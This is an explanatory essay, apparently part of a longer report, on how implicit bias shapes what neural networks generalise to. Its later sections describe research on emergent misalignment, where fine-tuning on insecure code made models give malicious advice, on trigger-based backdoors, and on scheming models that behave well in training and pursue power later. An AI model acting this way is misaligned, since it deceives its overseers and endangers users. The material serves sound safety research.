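With photographs, it is hard to tell which rule each copy learned, so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a task with known rules in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

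| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | Training and ordinary test |
| `()))` | false | false | Training and ordinary test |
| `())(` | true | false | Out-of-distribution test only |

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested each one on 1,000 strings for which the nesting and counting rules give different answers, and scored the answers by the nesting rule. A network that follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

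The networks clustered loosely around the rules. Sixty-six scored exactly 0%. Twenty-eight scored at least 90%, although only three labelled every string as the nesting rule does. The other 176 scored in between, so "it learned to nest" is often only an approximate description of a network.

### What tips the choice

The 270 networks cover every combination of three depths, two widths, three strengths of weight decay (including none), five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Width made no significant difference. Depth and weight decay had the largest effects:

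| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 30 networks count, and 18 use a cruder rule | All 60 count |
| 2 | Most lean towards nesting, with a wide spread | Nesting is more consistent, and all 30 networks favour it at the strongest setting |
| 3 | Very mixed | Still mixed, but closer to counting |

No one-layer network learned to nest. A plausible reason is that nesting takes two steps, computing the running totals and then checking them all, whereas counting needs only the final totals. Three-layer networks nested less often than two-layer ones, so adding layers did not always help.

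Li and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the training data. Either change often moved the score on the unfamiliar strings by ten percentage points or more, and the largest differences exceeded 90 points. The two sources of randomness had about equal influence, so fixing the starting weights would not have made the outcome predictable.

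The cruder rule in the table answers true if the string starts with an opening bracket and false otherwise. It would score about 75% on the ordinary test, because it is right on all the true strings and about half of the false ones. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on that test, so they must have been doing something else on familiar strings. But on the unfamiliar strings, their answers matched the first-symbol rule almost exactly.

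Li and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the first-symbol rule early and later learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through the same stage. Weight decay may remove what remains of the rule, since no network trained with it ended with the first-symbol rule. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, the networks' behavior is a problem for forecasting. A list of interpolators would leave out the first-symbol rule because it fits the training data badly, yet the rule determined what these networks did outside the training distribution.

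### Reading the rule from attention patterns

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with equal scores generalise differently because their internal algorithms differ, and that researchers therefore need to study those algorithms as well as test results. Li and colleagues tried to do this using only familiar strings. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for averaging over positions in the input. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head used at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer.

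Some attention heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

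They also tested forecasts on networks they had not used to make the forecasting rule. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used for the forecast | New networks, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
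| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If earlier networks with the same settings are available, the settings alone give the best forecast. The settings are almost useless for a combination nobody has tried, while the attention patterns still have some predictive value. But 0.73 is far from certainty, and the researchers could look for hierarchical heads only because they already knew nesting was a candidate rule.

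An attention pattern can predict which rule a network uses without helping the network apply it. In a second experiment, 79 transformers learned to turn statements into questions, and again two rules fitted the training data. One type of attention head predicted which rule a network would use on unfamiliar sentences, with a ranking probability of 0.76. But when Li and colleagues replaced those heads' attention weights with uniform ones, so that the heads averaged equally over all earlier positions, the networks' behaviour hardly changed.

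In the bracket networks, some hierarchical heads switch their attention according to how the string ends. When the researchers made attention uniform in networks whose heads behaved this way on unfamiliar strings, the networks followed the nesting rule *more* closely, so these heads had been interfering with the rule. This improvement disappeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead. Li and colleagues conjecture that such heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar input. A by-product can still be a good predictor of the rule without causing the network to follow it, but a different training procedure might produce the same by-product without the rule.

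### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

In shortcut learning, a network learns a rule that works on the training and test data but relies on an unintended cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Relying on the ink improved the classifier's test score because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so retraining with another random seed would probably not have removed the shortcut.

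Underspecification produces shortcuts that vary between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed about equally well with human ratings. The researchers then measured how far each version associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending only on the seeds.

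Simplicity bias is often part of the explanation, and it can do harm as well as good. If an easy cue and the intended one both fit the data, a preference for simple functions favours the easy cue. According to singular learning theory, a simpler solution can be favoured even when it fits slightly worse. The bracket experiment shows why it is hard to predict behaviour from this bias. Weight decay favours small weights, which is one measure of simplicity, but it moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. A prediction that assumed counting was the simpler rule would have been wrong about the two-layer networks.

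The training data also affect which cue a network follows, even through examples that do not test the rule directly. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied the same question-forming task. To turn "the dog that can't swim can run" into a question, English moves the main verb's "can" to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which here is "can't". In the training questions, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main verb, so both rules gave the correct answer.

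The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. All 50 seeds failed to learn the English rule when none of these statements had a clause in the middle, as the dog sentence does, but most seeds learned it when all of them did. When only some did, the networks whose behaviour settled ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions. Others kept switching between the rules during training while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady, so their answers to untested questions depend partly on when training stops.

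### A stable choice of the wrong goal

Training can also consistently select the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally passed the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. The behaviour was consistent across seeds, so comparing several trained agents would not have revealed the problem.

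The score alone can also make a failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident.

Inspecting the agent's internal state may not help much here. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes, apparently because that state did not represent the coin at all.

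Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helps, with a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a much smaller share may not be enough. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.001 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can leave it unchanged. If the coin is away from the end in 90% of the training levels, the same agent can lose up to 0.9. This argument proves that the failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on the inductive bias.

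Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret in levels where the coin has moved, so training concentrates on those levels. If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent is within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, current methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The guarantee also requires a way to generate the unusual levels and a correct reward in them, so it does not extend to situations that nobody could include in training.

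### Predicting the odds instead of the outcome

One reply is that engineers can predict the distribution of behaviours over seeds even if they can't predict how a single network will behave. The random-weight priors discussed earlier are an attempt to calculate this distribution, and engineers can estimate it directly by training repeatedly with different seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful networks rose gradually. That share is much better to extrapolate from than the result of one run.

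Extrapolation has limits even here. One-layer networks never succeeded on the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted a success rate of zero. Averages can also mislead. In the question task, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on unfamiliar questions, while six-layer networks mostly scored 100% or 0%. If 70% of a group of six-layer networks had learned the English rule, the group would have about the same average as the three-layer networks, though hardly any of its members would score near 70%.

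If a tenth of all training runs learn a harmful rule, an engineer needs about 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. With only three runs, the engineer has a 73% chance of not seeing it at all. If one run in a hundred learns it, the engineer needs about 300. Estimating a share near one half with 95% confidence takes about 96 runs for a margin of ten percentage points, and about 9,600 for a margin of one point. Li and colleagues had 15 runs for each combination of depth, width and weight decay, which gives a margin of about 25 points.

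Many behaviours can be studied with fewer runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared small language models trained with three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, and in 90% of cases the gap was at most 0.16. Three seeds are too few to rule out rare outcomes, but these results suggest that large differences between seeds are uncommon in ordinary grammar tests. Zhao and colleagues consider it too expensive to train large models from scratch with many seeds, so they took an existing model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, and trained the whole model further each time. This measures only the variation that arises after the reset.

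An engineer might also train several networks and keep the one that does best on a stress test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether that network would also do best on new data. It scored networks trained with different random seeds by how often a proof could rule out errors from small changes to the input. For handwritten digits, the networks' scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost data set, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so the best network on one test set could easily be mediocre on the other.

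Even the exact odds of learning each rule would not tell engineers which rule a particular network had learned. This matters because they usually deploy many copies of one trained network. If 90% of training runs learn the intended rule, there is a one in ten chance that every copy has the wrong one, and their errors will not average out. When the rival rules are as distinct as counting and nesting, testing the network on a few strings like `())(` would show which one it had learned, but choosing those strings requires knowing what the rival rules are.

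## How far the theory reaches large language models

The sixth premise is that results about simplified networks also hold for the systems people use. Many of the theorems so far describe a network that fits its training data exactly, so the first thing to check is whether language models fit theirs exactly.

### Whether language models interpolate

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word piece in a huge collection of text. Its loss on each piece is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A loss of zero would require a probability of 1 for every piece in the collection. Pretraining passes over most of the text only about once, so the model rarely gets a second chance at a passage, and the loss levels off well above zero. Part of the loss comes from the text itself. If a phrase continues in one way 70%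 of the time and in another way 30% of the time, and nothing earlier shows which is coming, the lowest average loss on new text is

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

Large language models are probably not overparameterised during pretraining. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has 50 tokens to fit for every parameter. Passages repeated many times in the training data are an exception, and models can recite some of them.

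When a model trains on each passage only once, its loss on a passage it has not yet seen is a fair estimate of its loss on new text from the same sources. The gap between training and test error, which the random-label experiment made hard to explain, therefore hardly arises. The second premise still holds, though, because models with the same average loss can behave differently in situations that the text rarely describes.

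Fine-tuning is closer to the theory. A model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on 6,000 examples has more than five million parameters per example. Engineers often train far fewer weights by using LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. With thin matrices of width 32, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix requires training 320,000 weights instead of 25 million. Even so, the model can usually fit a small dataset exactly after enough passes over it.

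| Earlier result | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on a small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions | Do not apply, because training stops far from an exact fit | Can apply approximately to the change from the pretrained weights |
| Double descent and benign overfitting | Do not apply to a single pass | Can apply if training continues to an exact fit |
| Fixed kernel | Poor description, because features change | Better description, because features change less |
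| Strong patterns learned before weak ones | Applies in outline | Applies in outline |
| Guarantees from built-in symmetry | Hold for any weights | Hold for any weights |
| Trade-off between fit and volume | Needs no exact fit, but the proofs cover Bayesian learning | Same |
| Underspecification | Remains | Remains |

The most useful of these results for fine-tuning is that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights. If fine-tuning is nearly linear in the parameters, as the evidence cited earlier suggests, it fits the new examples with roughly the smallest possible change to the pretrained weights. How that change affects other prompts depends on the pretrained model's kernel. Researchers can measure this kernel but cannot derive it from the architecture, because pretraining changes it.

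### Predicting averages

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare it to the parts of physics that describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. The theory they describe mainly predicts coarse aggregate statistics of training, and it is meant to give accurate predictions of the average case rather than guarantees for the worst case.

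Such predictions already help people who train language models. The loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, so developers can estimate a large model's loss from smaller ones. Theory also shows how to adjust the step size and starting weights as a network gets wider. With the right adjustment, the best step size for a transformer stays nearly constant across widths, so engineers can find it on a small model. But nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents of the power laws from first principles, and neither method predicts how a model will answer a particular prompt.

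Simon and colleagues expect that building up to a theory of language models will be "a heavy lift". They also expect that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they leave much of that work to interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Their list of open problems includes whether deep networks generally minimise some measure of complexity, and which measure.

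They are more hopeful about applying results from one network to another. They report that diffusion models with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same noise, and that the internal representations of different models become more similar as the models improve. If this holds widely, a theory of one network would apply to many. However, how similar two representations look depends on how researchers compare them, and models with similar representations may still behave differently on a rare prompt.

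### From low-level biases to traits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants predictions of the behaviour that averages leave out. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, argues that a model's inductive biases, not its training loss, govern how it behaves when it meets new kinds of input in deployment. It poses as an open question which choices of optimiser and architecture make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive. It also criticises most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution because they were devised afterwards and could not have predicted those failures.

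This position is compatible with Simon and colleagues' view, but it requires much more than their theory now offers. The biases that researchers can describe precisely concern norms, frequencies and degrees, while the Institute needs to know about traits such as honesty. It is doubtful whether anyone can express such traits in those mathematical terms.

Suppose a network outputs a positive number for "true" and a negative one for "false". Reversing the sign of every output weight reverses every answer. The two networks have the same weight norm, frequencies, degree and average sensitivity, so biases based on these properties don't favour the honest network. The preference for honest answers has to come from the data. The biases can still affect how broadly the network generalises from that data, and in one well-studied case the generalisation was much broader than researchers expected.

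### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw that was not labelled as insecure. The models learned to write insecure code and also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One model, asked about a troublesome husband, suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

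Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Among the fine-tuned models, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code.

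*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments in which the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version teaches a model to write the same kind of code, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The insecure-code model had also not simply stopped refusing harmful requests. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, and it answered innocuous questions maliciously much more often than models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

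Researchers the team surveyed before publication had not foreseen the result. The training data were compatible with at least two outcomes: a model that writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged, and one that is harmful in general. The implicit bias of fine-tuning concerns the size of the change in the weights, and a small change in the weights can alter behaviour on many prompts. Fine-tuning therefore need not produce the first outcome, although it is natural to expect it because it changes the model's behaviour less.

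Later work supports this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, because it is more efficient and more stable. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, which corresponds to the preference for small norms. It is stable if disturbing the weights raises the loss only a little, which corresponds to the preference for flat minima and large volumes.

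A model with two weights shows how the efficient solution can be the general one. Suppose each coding prompt has the features (3, 1) and every other prompt has the features (3, 0). The first feature is common to all prompts, and the second belongs only to coding. Training requires the model to give coding prompts a harmfulness score of 1.

| Solution | Weights | Sum of squares | Score on coding prompts | Score on other prompts |
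|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum-norm | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the value of the common feature were 1/3 instead of 3, the minimum-norm weights would be (0.3, 0.9), and the score on other prompts would be only 0.1. The bias toward minimum-norm weights is the same in both cases, so an engineer forecasting how far the harmfulness spreads would also need to know how strongly the pretrained model represents what coding prompts share with other prompts.

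OpenAI researchers may have found such a shared feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on pretraining documents quoting morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model pushed it towards misalignment. The researchers call the pattern a "toxic persona" and suggest it represents a simulated character, which would explain why many kinds of bad behaviour appear together. This explanation is for an effect that was already known, and it does not by itself predict which datasets will strengthen the pattern.

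### Replications in 2026

Other datasets produce the effect too, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Models fine-tuned on the advice data gave malicious answers 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

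The effect is less regular across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Yet Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a reported rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. It also warns against counting answers as misaligned when they are bad only because fine-tuning has damaged the model's abilities.

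The length of training also matters. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell. They tried several schedules for changing the step size, but none gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss.

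Changing the pretraining data did not prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI. That model misbehaved less than the others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. A low rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning was therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

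### Forecasting the effect from the data

Researchers are now trying to predict the effect before it happens. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning, then used it to predict how harmless the model's answer to each prompt would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between prompts. They trained the predictor on scores measured after fine-tuning, so engineers could not use it on a new dataset without first fine-tuning a model on that dataset or a similar one and testing the result.

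Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder test. Their forecasters had to predict whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, in a given model. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The final test used models and datasets that were new to the forecasters, and the models were stronger than those used to develop the forecasts.

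The table scores the forecasters by the same ranking probability as the forecasts for the bracket networks, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Forecaster | Ranking probability |
|---|---|
| The model that is to be fine-tuned | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Four separate estimates, combined by a formula | 0.801 |

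The best forecaster uses how often a kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier runs, how often the model already shows it, and two scores from a language model that reads the dataset. The first score measures how coherently the data push towards that kind of misbehaviour, and the second measures how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. The forecaster gives more weight to the second score, which is consistent with a general solution. The second score also had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that emerged.

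This is real progress on an effect that surprised researchers only a year earlier, but the forecasts are far from certain. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have given an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the best forecaster. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and used datasets of about 1,000 examples. When they removed suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

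None of the four estimates comes from a theory of implicit bias. The forecaster reads the data, judges them, and learns from earlier training runs how well such judgements predict the outcome. This can work without explaining why the misbehaviour spreads, but it is not guaranteed to work for a different training method.

### The dispute over deceptive models

In emergent misalignment, a few ordinary questions reveal the problem. A deceptive model would be harder to detect, because it would behave well in training and testing and pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He uses the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers counts the kinds of model that training could produce:

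1. A model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because many such goals give it a reason to behave well until training is over.
3. Many more kinds of schemer than of other models therefore do well in training.
4. Without a reason to expect otherwise, we should take seriously the chance that training produces a schemer.

Carlsmith relies on this loose conclusion rather than an exact count. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. The second premise needs further assumptions, including that good behaviour in training would help the model achieve its goals later.

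Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), mainly attacks the step from the third premise to the fourth. Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on all new data, because functions that fit the training examples and fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new data. They also question the first two premises, which treat a goal as a separate part of the model that could be exchanged for another. In their view, a network's goals are a description of its behaviour.

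The comparison with test accuracy shows that counting functions equally is a bad way to predict what training selects. A defender of the counting argument can instead weight each kind of model by its share of parameter space. But nobody has measured those shares for schemers and honest models, so the weighted argument supports neither side.

Carlsmith also considers the argument that if training favours simple solutions, and almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, then some schemer's goal is probably simpler than the goals the developers intended. But a schemer has to work out when to behave well, which takes extra computation, and Carlsmith doubts that the difference in simplicity is large. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach a similar worry through the local learning coefficient. They add that, if gradient descent follows the Bayesian preference, training may favour a simple,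 misaligned solution for a while and move to the intended one later.

The answer depends on the measure of simplicity, as it did for the bracket networks, and no one has calculated such a measure for a schemer.

Belrose and Pope also argue that implicit bias makes deception less likely. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, they regard a treacherous turn (a sudden change from good to harmful conduct) as a high-frequency function, because behaviour shifts abruptly between training and deployment. Spectral bias would then make networks unlikely to learn it. A commenter on the article objected that this is too vague, because nobody has shown how to judge whether a high-level behaviour consists of low frequencies.

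Another, more exact objection is that frequency depends on how we represent the input. Let *x*₁ be +1 in training and −1 in deployment, and let *x*₂ be +1 if a request deserves help and −1 if it does not. A consistent model outputs *x*₂, and a treacherous one outputs *x*₁*x*₂. For bits, degree corresponds to frequency, and the bias towards low degree favours *x*₂ (degree 1) over *x*₁*x*₂ (degree 2), as it did in the experiments with withheld inputs.

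Now suppose that the network's internal features are *x*₁ and *u* = *x*₁*x*₂. The treacherous rule is then *u*, which has degree 1. The consistent rule, *x*₂, becomes *x*₁*u* because *x*₁² = 1, so it has degree 2. The same bias towards low degree now favours the treacherous rule. The feature *u* could stand for "helping here serves the model's own goal". A schemer described this way follows one rule throughout, and only its circumstances change. The frequency argument therefore needs evidence about which features a large model has, and the spectral bias of a simple network does not provide it.

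Language models can learn to change their behavior suddenly if the training data include examples of the change. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it was absent, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. The result rules out the strongest version of the frequency argument, in which networks cannot learn such a switch at all. It does not show that training would produce such a switch without examples of one, which is what Carlsmith and his critics disagree about.

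## What the theory can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It divides the main claim into claims small enough to support with a test, a calculation or a proof.

The evidence has to be stronger when a failure would do more harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that critical computer-controlled systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, so they prefer to trust the learned parts as little as possible and guard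 them with simpler systems. A theory of implicit bias could supply some of the missing understanding, but only if an assessor can check its claims.

### What a checkable claim looks like

A claim of this kind needs stated assumptions, a prediction that someone can check on the actual network, and a margin of error. The theory of ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer can provide all three. For example, if a network passes through the earlier training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4), and can again add a straight line without a penalty, its total change of slope is at least 3 and at most half the sum of the squared weights.

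Suppose an engineer finds that the trained network fits all four points and that half the sum of its squared weights is 3.08. A fit that predicts a value *p* above 0.5 at *x* = 1.5 has a total change of slope of at least 8*p* − 1. If *p* is slightly below 0, the total change is at least 3 − 4*p*. The network's prediction at *x* = 1.5 must therefore lie between −0.02 and 0.51. If the engineer can also defend the assumption that the true function's total change of slope is at most 3, the true value lies between 0 and 0.5, and the error is at most 0.52.

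The engineer can measure from the weights how close the network came to the minimum-norm solution, so there is no need to trust a theorem about training. Implicit bias only explains why the measured sum is likely to be small. The same method limits the network's output at every input between the training points, so it covers more than running the network at *x* = 1.5 would.

No comparable check exists for the whole behaviour of a large network. The closest results are narrower. For example, built-in symmetry gives guarantees that hold for any weights, and layer normalisation limits the average output of very wide networks.

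### Bounds that hold for any training method

A generalisation bound limits the error on new inputs from the training distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compare two probability distributions over functions. The prior *P* must be fixed without looking at the *n* training examples, and the posterior *Q* may depend on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *Q* satisfies

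true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln((2 + √(2*n*))/δ)) / 2*n*]

where both errors are averages over functions drawn from *Q*. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the average, under *Q*, of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)), and it measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If *Q* consists of a single function *h*, it equals ln(1/*P*(*h*)), and the result is nearly the same as the bound in Wilson's argument. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a function that takes *b* bits to describe has a KL term of about *b* × ln 2.

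In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied a slightly tighter version to guardrail models, which judge whether another model's answers are safe. They fine-tuned five such models, with up to 8 billion parameters. The original model is taken as given, so only the change made by fine-tuning has to be described.

On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled prompts and answers, the change from standard LoRA took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. Even at 0.8 million bits, the square-root term in the bound is 0.96 when δ is 0.05, so the bound is almost useless. Lamb and colleagues' most compressed change to an 8-billion-parameter model takes only 80 bits, which reduces the term to about 0.01. With compressed changes, they certified upper bounds on the error rate of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model,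 but the measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with standard LoRA.

How much 80 bits add also depends on the number of examples. With 792 examples, the size of their smallest collection, they would add about 20 percentage points instead of one.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained similar results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge and database tasks. They first trained a large, unrestricted update, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The tiny updates kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the large ones.

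These guarantees apply to large models, but only if the original model did not learn from the examples used in the bound, which may be hard to establish for a public data set. They depend little on implicit bias, because the proofs hold for any training algorithm and the researchers had to impose the simplicity that makes the bounds useful. Any bias that ordinary fine-tuning has towards changes with short descriptions was too weak to give a useful bound with the encodings they tried.

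### What a shift does to a bound

Both sets of guarantees stop applying when the distribution changes, unless someone limits the change. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which a system errs are one such set, so if the right answers stay the same,

error after the shift ≤ error before it + total variation distance

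If the error was 4% and the distance is 0.10, the new error is at most 14%. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, the distance is 1, so the bound gives no information. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the added probability falls on inputs the system gets wrong.

Finding an upper limit for the distance is difficult. Engineers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Kang and colleagues did to measure shift. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, the distance is at least 0.8. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

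The bound can also hide a serious failure. If a new situation makes up 0.1% of use and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.001 and the error can rise from 4% to at most 4.1%, even if the system fails every time the situation occurs.

An engineer can avoid measuring the distance by testing the model on new labelled data from the new situation, but the situation is then no longer untested. Zhu and colleagues show that if the model was chosen without using those data, its description length no longer matters. With 1,000 independent examples, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

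Theories of implicit bias can make predictions where the distance bound gives none. Suppose a network learns *x*² between −3 and 3 and is then used on inputs between 4 and 5. The distributions do not overlap, but if the network continues in a straight line with the right value and slope at 3, its error will be between 1 and 4. A particular network may not continue this way, because predictions from implicit bias usually describe the average or typical result, whereas the distance bound holds for whatever function training returned.

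An assessor can measure how typical a behaviour is by retraining the network with different seeds. If 300 such networks all extrapolate in a straight line, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on the share of exceptions, for that architecture, data and training method. The assessor could use that figure as prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference. For a large language model, 300 training runs would be far too expensive.

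### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

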